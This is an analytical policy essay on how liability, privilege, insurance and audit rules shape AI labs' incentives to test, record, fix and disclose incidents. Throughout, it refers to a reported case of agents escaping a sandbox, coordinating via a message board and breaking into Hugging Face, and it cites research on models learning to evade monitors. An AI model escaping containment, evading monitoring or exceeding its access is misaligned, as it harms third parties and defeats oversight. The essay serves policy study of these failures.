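A patient safety organisation is a federally listed body that collects reports from many hospitals, looks for patterns and advises the hospitals on preventing errors. Material that a hospital prepares for and reports to such an organisation is called patient safety work product. The 2005 act keeps this material out of discovery and evidence in federal and state cases, and out of most disciplinary proceedings against doctors. The protection applies against both private plaintiffs and the government, which makes it the broadest of the five.

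Hospitals and patients have repeatedly disputed which documents the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act protects. Many states require hospitals to record serious incidents, and a hospital may want to use the same report for the state and for its patient safety organisation. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the family of a woman who died after surgery wanted the hospital's incident report. The Kentucky Supreme Court held that the act didn't protect information the state required hospitals to record. The federal health department took a similar position in 2016 guidance.

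Florida voters amended the state constitution in 2004 to give patients access to records of medical errors. The state's supreme court held in 2017 that the federal act didn't override that right for records the state required. But in 2024 a federal appeals court held in *In re BayCare Medical Group* that a document can qualify for the act's protection even if the hospital also uses it for another purpose.

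Both sides have a reasonable argument. A hospital that expects a court to release its analysis may write a less candid one. But if hospitals could withhold any error record by sending it to a patient safety organisation, injured patients might never find out what happened. An AI law that copied this privilege would create the same dispute, because labs already have to keep incident records for other purposes, such as complying with the EU's code of practice.

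### Cybersecurity

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing a cyber threat indicator in the way the 2015 act allows. An indicator is technical information about a threat, such as the address of a server an attacker is using. Companies that exchange indicators are also exempt from antitrust law. This exemption goes further than the reassurance regulators gave in 2014. If companies share an indicator with the federal government, they keep any privilege or trade secret rights in it, and journalists can't obtain it through public records laws. Regulators generally can't use it to act against a company's lawful activities.

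The act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about a breach, but not over the breach itself. If a bank shares the address of a server used to steal its customers' data, the customers can't sue the bank for sharing the address, but they can still sue it for poor security.

Companies that receive warnings get some protection too. The act doesn't create a duty to respond to an indicator, so joining a sharing group doesn't by itself oblige a company to investigate thousands of alerts. But the act doesn't clearly stop a plaintiff from citing a warning as evidence that the company knew of a danger.

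In early December 2026, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) was due to expire on 11 December unless Congress extended it again. It had first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress later renewed it retroactively to that date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, and then extended it again in a stopgap measure. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long extension because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech, according to *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026).

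A lab can probably use the act to share some information about an AI incident. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could have sent other companies the addresses and methods its agents had used. An explanation of how training made the agents so persistent fits the act's definitions less well. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI, but that Congress should update them.

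### Self-reported pollution and later repairs

The EPA's audit policy is unusual because companies report directly to the agency that could punish them. An EPA penalty has two main parts. One takes back the money a company saved by breaking the law, and the other punishes the violation according to its seriousness. The EPA waives the second part for a company that meets all the policy's conditions, which include finding the violation through a systematic audit. It cuts that part by 75% for a company that meets every condition except the systematic audit.

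Suppose a factory saved $50,000 by not installing a filter and would normally owe that amount plus a $200,000 penalty. Under EPA policy, it pays only the $50,000 if it found the violation in a regular audit, but $100,000 if a manager noticed it by chance. The difference gives the factory a reason to set up regular audits. The EPA also says it won't recommend criminal charges against a company that qualifies, though it may still pursue individuals.

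This is a policy rather than a statute, and it restricts only the EPA. People living near the factory can still sue and ask for the audit in discovery. The EPA says it won't routinely request companies' audit reports, but it has opposed state laws that make them privileged.

Rule 407 protects safety fixes rather than reports. After an injury, a company may worry that fixing the cause will look like an admission that the product was dangerous. The rule therefore stops a plaintiff from using the fix to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. The plaintiff can still use it for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that.

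The federal rule applies to fixes but not necessarily to the investigation that led to them. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the rule didn't exclude a manufacturer's analysis of a fire in one of its machines. If OpenAI improves its monitoring after an escape, a plaintiff in federal court generally can't use the improvement to prove that OpenAI was careless, but may be able to use an internal memo explaining why the old monitoring failed. This would encourage a lab to fix the problem without writing down the cause.

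California's version of the rule is narrower, because the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it didn't apply to strict product liability. The court thought a mass manufacturer would improve a dangerous product anyway, because leaving it unchanged would lead to more lawsuits. The same reasoning may apply to a model with millions of users, although it is weaker for a research model that the lab will soon retire.

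### Do these arrangements produce more reports?

The aviation system received about 400 reports a month when it began, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and now usually gets more than 10,000. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. But the number of reports is a poor measure of danger. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic stopped much air travel, and that drop doesn't show that each flight became safer.

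Legal protection alone doesn't guarantee participation. The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated service for exchanging indicators under the 2015 act. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) shows that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, although the law protected them throughout. The number of indicators rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, mainly because of one company, which supplied 89% of those available to all participants. The inspector general warned that the service would be vulnerable if its top contributors left, as a federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators did in 2022.

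Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal of the act, although the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Companies that already share threat information may do so mainly because it helps them defend their own systems.

Hospital staff fail to report most errors. Classen and colleagues (2011) reviewed the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals to compare ways of finding harm. Together, the methods found 393 adverse events. Staff had voluntarily reported only 4 of them. In 2012, the health department's inspector general found that hospital staff hadn't reported 86% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, often because they didn't realise the events should be reported. Legal privilege can make a worried doctor more willing to report an error, but it doesn't help if the doctor thinks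 a bad reaction to a drug is normal.

Companies use the EPA's policy, but *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the typical violation they reported was minor compared with those the agency found itself, and often concerned paperwork or reporting. Companies may have fixed their serious violations quietly, failed to look for them, or hoped that reporting minor ones would make the agency less suspicious. The policy also excludes violations involving serious harm, which makes it less useful for the worst cases.

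In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action, and also if they had immunity from prosecution. This suggests that leniency works better when a company has reason to fear the regulator will find the problem anyway, as in the earlier example of a lab deciding whether to disclose an escaped agent.

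### Do more reports mean fewer accidents?

Reports to NASA helped bring about the sterile cockpit rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks in an airliner's cockpit during critical phases of flight. Reports also prompt smaller fixes. In 2023, NASA alerted Los Angeles International Airport to confusing taxiway markings. The airport replied that the area met the standards but that it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that could be hard to see in bad weather. A compliance check would miss this kind of problem, because the markings followed the rules but could still mislead a pilot.

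But NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents the reporting system has prevented is "unknowable". Flying became much safer after 1976 for many other reasons, including better engines, training and navigation. After the TWA 514 crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. It is hard to separate the effect of this equipment from that of the reporting system, since both followed the same accident.

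The evidence from hospitals is discouraging. The inspector general estimated that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered some harm in October 2008, around the time the first patient safety organisations were starting. In a similar review, the estimate for October 2018 was 25%. In 2025, the inspector general reported that hospitals had captured about half of the harm to the 2018 patients, compared with 14% in the earlier study. The reviews differed in some ways, so the trend is uncertain, but hospitals seem to have become much better at noticing harm and not much better at preventing it.

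Hospitals are more positive. In a 2019 report by the inspector general, 59% of general hospitals said they worked with a patient safety organisation, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent future events. They may be right about particular errors, but the survey collected participants' opinions and did not measure harm.

The best evidence that disclosure improves safety comes from pollution regulation. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, compared facilities that disclosed violations to the EPA with similar ones that didn't. The facilities that disclosed later complied better with the law and had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals. The researchers could match facilities only on measurable characteristics, so some of the difference may come from managers who were already determined to improve. Even so, the result is evidence against the view that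 disclosure is only for show.

Reports can't prevent accidents if nobody studies them. By the late 2010s, England's national reporting system for the health service received about 2 million reports a year, but clinicians at the national level routinely read only those about death or severe harm. Macrae (2016), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argues that healthcare copied aviation's practice of collecting reports but paid too little attention to investigating and acting on them.

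Aviation is selective too. Two analysts screen each report, usually within five working days, but fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 safety alerts. Selecting reports is sensible if the analysts choose well, since repeated reports of the same confusing junction don't each need an investigation.

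### What the more successful systems share

Aviation has the clearest success at getting people to report, and its reports go to an organisation separate from the authority that imposes penalties. Hospitals also report to an organisation that can't punish them. The EPA's experience suggests that companies will sometimes report directly to an enforcer, but mostly when they get a clear reduction in penalties and have reason to expect an inspection. Enforcement can stay strong when a separate organisation receives the reports, because the FAA can still investigate violations it discovers independently.

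The aviation, hospital and cybersecurity arrangements all leave the underlying facts available to anyone who can find them elsewhere. This makes the protection easier to justify to victims, who lose a convenient summary but not the evidence. It also limits what the protection can achieve. If OpenAI had been able to report the Hugging Face attack under a rule like the one for railways, a plaintiff suing for damages couldn't have quoted the report, but could still have asked for the monitoring alert of 27 June and the messages in which responders advised that the test could continue.

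None of the reporting systems fully protects people from punishment for crimes or deliberate misconduct. Without these exclusions, a company could break a rule on purpose and avoid punishment by promptly reporting it. However, people may not know whether the exclusions cover their conduct. A pilot can usually tell whether she missed an altitude by accident, but a lab that knowingly resumes a risky test and then loses control of an agent has made both a deliberate decision and a mistake. A law for AI would have to specify which of the two determines whether the lab is protected.

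The reports also have to reach someone who can fix the problem. NASA can't order an airport to repaint a taxiway, so it removes the identifying details and sends an alert to the airport or the FAA. It also publishes a monthly newsletter for everyone else, which shows people that someone reads their reports.

### Where AI differs

Frontier developers are much harder to keep anonymous. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft through the same airports, so NASA can describe a near miss without revealing who was involved. Only a few companies train frontier models, and their serious incidents are distinctive. A report that a developer's agents had broken into a model-hosting platform during a hacking test would point to OpenAI, even with every name removed. The same problem could make California's planned summary of anonymised incidents either very vague or easy to trace to particular companies.

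The risks of reporting also differ between aviation and AI. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears losing her licence, which the FAA can promise not to take, whereas an engineer at an AI lab mainly fears losing her job, and the company fears lawsuits. If only six people knew about a failed test, the engineer's managers could probably work out who had reported it. A reporting system for AI would have to protect her from her employer, and its designers would have to decide separately how much to protect the company.

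AI reports may also contain details that are valuable or dangerous. To explain properly how a model escaped its sandbox, a lab might have to reveal how it trained the model, which would help its competitors. But competitors whose models have the same weakness are also the ones who most need the warning. A report about a confusing taxiway is safe to send to every pilot in the country, but a working method for escaping a sandbox would help attackers. NASA's combination of a private alert and a public newsletter could work for AI, as long as the newsletter left out the method.

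AI also lacks a long accident record. When NASA's system began, investigators had studied air crashes for decades and could judge which near misses resembled past disasters. Records of AI incidents come mostly from private, voluntary databases, which leave out many events, as Agarwal and Nene (2025) argue in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*. Nobody yet knows whether agents leaving each other notes is an early sign of a disaster or mostly harmless.

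In the hospital studies, reviewers checked staff reports against patients' charts to measure how much harm staff had missed. Without waiting for accidents, an outside reviewer could similarly take a random sample of a lab's agent logs, look for escapes and compare the result with what the lab had reported. A low number of reports would then be easier to interpret.

A reporting system for AI would also have to cover more than released products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended reporting adverse events to monitor AI's effects after deployment. But an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Aviation has less trouble with this because anyone, including a mechanic who notices a faulty part in a hangar, can report a hazard before it injures somebody.

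Even a well-designed reporting system would leave a lab with much of its legal exposure. A protected report could help a company explain an accident to other labs, but none of the five arrangements would clearly have kept the red-teamer's chat message about deleted backups out of the patient's lawsuit.

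## How can labs and regulators keep legal incentives from distorting safety work?

No single legal rule gives a lab good reasons to test, record, fix and disclose, and a rule that encourages one of these can discourage another. A lab that has to report every escaped agent, for example, gains a reason to monitor its agents less closely. A combination of rules works better, and the most promising one would leave labs liable for the harm they cause, make them report escapes even if nobody is hurt, keep those reports out of damages suits, and let independent auditors check the logs.

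### Seven options compared

The table shows how each option would probably change a lab's incentives if a legislature adopted it alone.

| Option | Test | Record | Fix | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory near-miss reporting | Less, unless the law also requires monitoring | Less for small escapes | Slightly more, since a regulator may follow up | Much more, at least to the regulator |
| Evidentiary protection for reports | Little change, since plaintiffs can still use test results | More candid analysis, but only inside the report | Little change | More |
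| Reduced penalties for disclosure and repair | More, if systematic testing earns a bigger discount | More, to prove the lab qualifies | Much more, if there is a deadline | More, if the regulator might find out anyway |
| Legal duty to test | Much more for the tests the law names | More, to prove the lab ran them | Little change, unless the duty covers results | Little change |
| Strict liability | Much more, if victims can sue and the lab can pay | Less fear of memos about who knew what | Much more | Less, if silence stops victims from suing |
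| Required insurance | More, if test results affect the price | More, if the insurer asks for records | More, if repairs lower the price | More to the insurer, not to the public |
| Independent audits with safe harbors for auditors | More, if auditors look beyond the lab's own promises | Much more | More, if auditors come back to check | More, since hiding an incident is riskier |

Mandatory reporting depends on somebody checking whether labs comply. In the earlier example of an agent that left its sandbox for an hour, the lab saved money on average by staying silent because the incident had only a 2% chance of being discovered. If auditors raised that chance to 10%, silence would cost $3 million on average (10% of $30 million), compared with $1 million for reporting.

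*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a hybrid reporting system in which developers must report and users may do so voluntarily. For unreleased models, employees and outside evaluators are best placed to report voluntarily, so the system would have to accept their reports too.

A penalty discount is a weak incentive when the full penalty is small. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a 75% discount like the EPA's would save a lab at most $750,000, which is probably much less than the cost of delaying a release. A legislature could offer a stronger incentive by barring punitive damages against a lab that reported a danger and fixed it on time. Victims would still receive full compensation, and the lab would have less reason to fear its own records of the danger.

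A legal duty to test would remove the advantage of not looking for dangers, but only for those the legislature had thought of. The duty would also have to cover containment, because the attack on Hugging Face began in the sort of test it would require. A legislature could also address the problem in *Valentine*, where nobody could know what the missing tests would have shown, by making a lab that skipped a required test prove that the test would have made no difference.

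Proposals for strict liability have mostly been narrower than the version in the earlier worked example. An Illinois bill, H.B. 5044, would treat chatbots as products and let courts hold their providers strictly liable for harm, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that supports it. The bill might not cover an unreleased agent that escapes during a test, because such an agent isn't obviously a chatbot. A Rhode Island bill that AI Frontiers described in 2025 came closer to the worked example. It covered injuries to people who weren't using the model, even if the developer had been careful, as long as a human who did the same thing would have been negligent or acted intentionally.

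### The Illinois liability shield

SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, introduced in Illinois in February 2026, would reduce frontier developers' liability. A developer that had published two documents would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly.

A critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

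One of the documents is a safety and security protocol, which summarises the developer's tests, danger thresholds and safeguards. The developer must follow it before releasing the model. The other is a transparency report, published at release, which summarises the test results and what the developer did about any risks. The developer can redact trade secrets and other proprietary information from both.

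There are also several ways to keep the shield without meeting these conditions in full:

- A developer doesn't have to publish anything for a new model if it doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference from one it has already evaluated.
- A developer with a similar protocol counts as compliant if it agrees to be bound by the safety requirements in the EU's code of practice, or lets a federal agency test its models under a suitable agreement.
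- Compliance with another state's substantially similar framework also counts.

Critics of the bill object that a lab could replace care with paperwork. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on stricter liability bills, who called publication "a very weak requirement" in exchange for "near total protection from liability". Anat Lior of Drexel University said that people who carry out highly dangerous activities typically have to pay for the harm they cause, whatever their state of mind. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

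The text supports the critics, because it sets no standard for how good a protocol has to be. The developer has to summarise its danger thresholds and how it will tell whether a model has reached one, but for its response it only has to provide "an illustrative summary of the potential actions the developer may take". A negligent lab that followed a weak protocol would therefore not be liable for a catastrophe.

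The bill would also give labs more reason not to look for dangers. Recklessness usually requires awareness of the danger, so a lab that ran a test and ignored the result could lose its liability shield, while a lab that had never promised to run the test would keep it. In the earlier worked example, if the shield covered the harm, the expected cost of not testing would fall from $2 million to zero.

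The threshold could also mean that a lab owes nothing if its negligence causes $1.1 billion of property damage, but owes the full amount if the damage is $900 million.

A defender of the bill could argue that damages don't deter the worst disasters because no lab could pay for them, but that is a better argument for making labs buy insurance than for giving them immunity. The defender could also argue that immunity might persuade lawyers to let engineers publish more, but the redactions the bill allows would let a lab publish very little.

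Cutinello, reporting on a state Senate hearing, described SB 3444 as an OpenAI initiative. In April, the company defended its approach as a way to reduce serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. A month later, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. She said OpenAI had backed the bill as part of a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the safe harbor for an endorsement.

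This explanation is hard to accept because the bill contains little else. It requires the protocol and the report only as conditions of the shield, so a developer that didn't want the shield could ignore both.

The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). BillTrack50 (2026) still listed it in committee in July, and it does not appear to have moved since. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, a stricter bill that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed.

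### Can insurers act as safety regulators?

A lab with $200 million in assets has little financial reason to worry about the part of a $1 billion claim that it couldn't pay. If the law required it to buy $1 billion of insurance, an insurer would have to pay the claim and would charge the lab for the risk. If the insurer also charged less for well-tested models, the lab would have a reason to test. But insurance can also create what economists call moral hazard, where a company is less careful because somebody else pays for its accidents.

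*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce more harm than they encourage. Supporters can point to insurers that enforced safety codes, audited their customers and funded safety research. Sceptics cite insurers that underpriced risk to win business, or encouraged customers to avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information. The breach investigations described earlier are closer to the sceptics' examples, since cyber insurers sent clients to law firms that discouraged written reports.

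Trout concludes that insurers can help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. If a product hurts the people who buy it, the company loses customers even without a lawsuit, but Hugging Face wasn't OpenAI's customer when the agents broke in. He proposes an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages a few major developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Developers would not be allowed to use a "pure captive", an insurer that a company owns and uses to insure only itself.

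Members of a mutual insurer would pay for each other's accidents, so each would want the others inspected. They would also have some control over whether a rival could get cover, which could cause antitrust problems. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the paper but could benefit from a mandate.

Insurers are probably not ready. According to Trout and colleagues, most of their exposure to AI agents comes from existing policies whose prices don't account for it, and some insurers have started to exclude AI risks. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

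Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but the length of task that AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so claims data quickly goes out of date. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers set prices partly from performance tests instead. They think insurers could provide billions in cover by 2030 if the industry cooperates, but that the largest risks may need a mutual or government support. If a legislature required $1 billion of catastrophe cover in 2027, labs might not find an insurer willing to sell it.

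Insurance also wouldn't make a lab tell the public anything. Trout and colleagues therefore want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and to set up a voluntary, anonymised database at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for other reports.

### What should auditors check?

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. In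 September, OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

A compliance audit is only as demanding as the promises the auditor checks. If a framework promises monitoring "appropriate to the level of risk", an auditor could approve almost any monitoring.

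*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits that would compare a lab's practices with regulations and industry best practice as well as the lab's own policies. Auditors would interview staff, read internal records and examine models the lab uses only internally. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know auditing well but whose organisations could gain from more of it.

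Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception, but levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. The paper calls for the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. Unless methods improve quickly, the first Illinois audits may therefore miss an incident that a lab is determined to hide.

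Auditors could still make escapes harder to hide by choosing the logs themselves. If a lab had logs from 100,000 agent runs and 1,200 of them showed an escape, a random sample of 300 logs would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of those. If only one log showed an escape, the chance would be 0.3%, so auditors would also have to follow up monitoring alerts and unusual network traffic. This takes skilled people, and AI Frontiers warned in 2025 that there weren't enough qualified auditors.

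An auditor who depends on a lab for future work may be reluctant to criticise it, as METR's experience suggests. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, setting standard terms that stop labs from shopping for a lenient auditor, and requiring waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors. They also want an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises financial auditors in the United States.

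The paper recommends safe harbors for good-faith auditing and safety research, provided that auditors follow established best practices. For example, an auditor might copy a log that turns out to contain a customer's password. If she followed the required procedures, the lab couldn't sue her, but she would lose that protection if she took the log home on her own laptop. The paper also says that safe harbors must not create a "liability gap". If the password leaked because the lab was careless, its customers could still sue the lab, whereas SB 3444 would have protected the developer.

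Regulators should also require an independent check of a lab's fixes, using a monitor the lab did not use in training. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) shows with a mathematical model that penalising only the misbehaviour a monitor detects can teach an AI system to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, so a fall in detections doesn't prove that a fix worked. Hochberg also wants incident reports to state how long the lab took to detect the problem and trace its source, and whether the fix removed the cause or only penalised the behaviour.

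### What a lab can do without a new law

Labs could adopt several procedures now, though no published study appears to have tested them in an AI company.

The dismissals at OpenAI show why employees need written rules on sharing information with evaluators. A lab could list what anyone may discuss, such as how a colleague built a dataset, and what needs approval, such as training methods or the names of outside companies. A named person should answer questions within one working day, because an evaluator's visit may last only two days. When METR asked how OpenAI had selected its transcripts, an engineer with such rules could have removed the companies' names and sent the rest that afternoon. The lab should judge employees by the rules in force when they spoke.

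After an incident, the safety team should investigate the cause and write a full account. If the lawyers need an analysis for the lab's defence, they should commission a separate one, with its own staff and budget. The lab would have to accept that a court will probably order it to produce the technical account. Lawyers could still ask engineers to separate what they found in the logs from what they suspect, which would stop a mistaken early theory from looking like an admission. A second investigation would cost more, but the lab's researchers would do most of the technical work anyway.

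The technical account should include recommendations, and managers should answer each one in writing. If they reject a firewall rule because another control already blocks the same route, a note explaining this is much better evidence of care than no answer.

Findings also have to reach the right engineers quickly. A lab could set a deadline of 24 hours for a fault in a running system and five working days for anything else. Lawyers could edit a version meant for outsiders but would not be allowed to delay the internal one. In July, OpenAI resumed its tests before the leaders of the response knew about the message board. There is no public evidence that lawyers caused this, but a deadline would help whatever the cause.

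If a lawyer blocks a test, the lab should record what the test was meant to find out, who blocked it, what the team will do instead and when the lab will reconsider. The legal reasoning can go in a separate privileged memo. Lawyers may dislike keeping this record because a plaintiff could use it, but that risk should also make managers think harder before they cancel a test. Some refusals are easy to defend; for example, few jurors would blame a lab for testing with lawful proxies instead of generating illegal images of children.

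A lab can also fix its disclosure criteria before anything goes wrong. For example, it might publish an account within 30 days whenever an agent enters another organisation's systems or disables monitoring, and a quarterly count of all other losses of control by severity. If OpenAI had done this, the public would have known about all of its 80-plus incidents, and the state would have had much less basis to allege concealment. A lab that announced its criteria and then broke them could face a consumer protection claim, so a cautious lab might keep them internal and ask a board committee to enforce them.

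### A combined design for the Hugging Face incident

Suppose the following rules had been in force since the start of 2026:

1. A developer reports any event in which an agent gets outside its assigned environment or interferes with monitoring, whether or not anyone is harmed. It reports lesser misbehaviour as a monthly count.
2. Reports go to a technical office that can't impose penalties. If an agent enters another organisation's systems, the developer also notifies that organisation and the attorney general.
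3. The developer sends a short notice within 72 hours of having a reasonable belief that an event has occurred. It sends a full account within 30 days and an independent check of the fix within 90. Before it restarts a test, it tells the office what it has fixed.
4. Nobody can use the notice or the account as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The underlying logs, messages and testimony remain available.
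5. A developer that reports on time and fixes the problem gets 75% off any penalty for the event, unless it knowingly restarted a test without fixing an escape.
6. Auditors choose a sample of agent logs every year and compare it with the developer's reports.

Illinois already has a similar timetable. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), SB 315 gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But every report goes to the attorney general, who enforces the law, as well as to the state's emergency agency. Congress would have to pass the rule on evidence, because federal courts generally don't have to follow a state's rules on what a jury can hear. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane wants a national law with mandatory safety standards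 and expects an opportunity in early 2027.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew or did | What the design would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed some agents outside their limits | A notice to the technical office within 72 hours |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to the message board | A notice by 30 June |
| 7 July | It resumed the tests | A statement of what it had fixed, before restarting |
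| 20 July | It found Hugging Face's credentials in its agents' files | Notices to the office, Hugging Face and the attorney general by 23 July, a full account by 19 August and a check of the fix by 18 October |

OpenAI came close to meeting the later deadlines, though it was not required to. It announced its involvement on 21 July and published its technical report on 26 August, a week after the full account would have been due. The earlier notices would have made more difference, because the one due on 30 June would have reached the office 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

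An overworked official might have filed that notice away without reading it properly. But OpenAI would also have had to explain its fixes before 7 July, and whoever wrote the explanation would have had good reason to ask what the June alert had found.

If Hugging Face sued for the cost of its investigation and repairs, it could not quote OpenAI's notices or full account. It could still obtain the June alert, the agents' logs and the messages in which responders advised that the test could continue, and question the engineers under oath. It would usually have to prove negligence, unless the legislature also made developers strictly liable for damage caused by escaped agents.

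The protection would not cover public assurances that OpenAI made elsewhere, such as its claims of constant oversight. It also would not cover a state's request for an injunction, because a judge deciding whether OpenAI's tests are still dangerous needs the best available account of what went wrong. OpenAI's lawyers would have a fair objection to this second exception, since California is already using the company's later disclosures in this way.

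OpenAI would remain liable for any harm its negligence caused, for misleading statements and for breaches of its own safety framework. It would also owe penalties for any notice it failed to send in May or June. Whether it kept the discount for the attack itself would depend on whose knowledge counted when it restarted the tests. The on-call responders had dealt with the alert about the message board, but the people leading the response didn't know the board existed. If only the leaders' knowledge counted, a lab could protect its discount by keeping them uninformed. The law should therefore count what any employee responsible for the test or the response knew.
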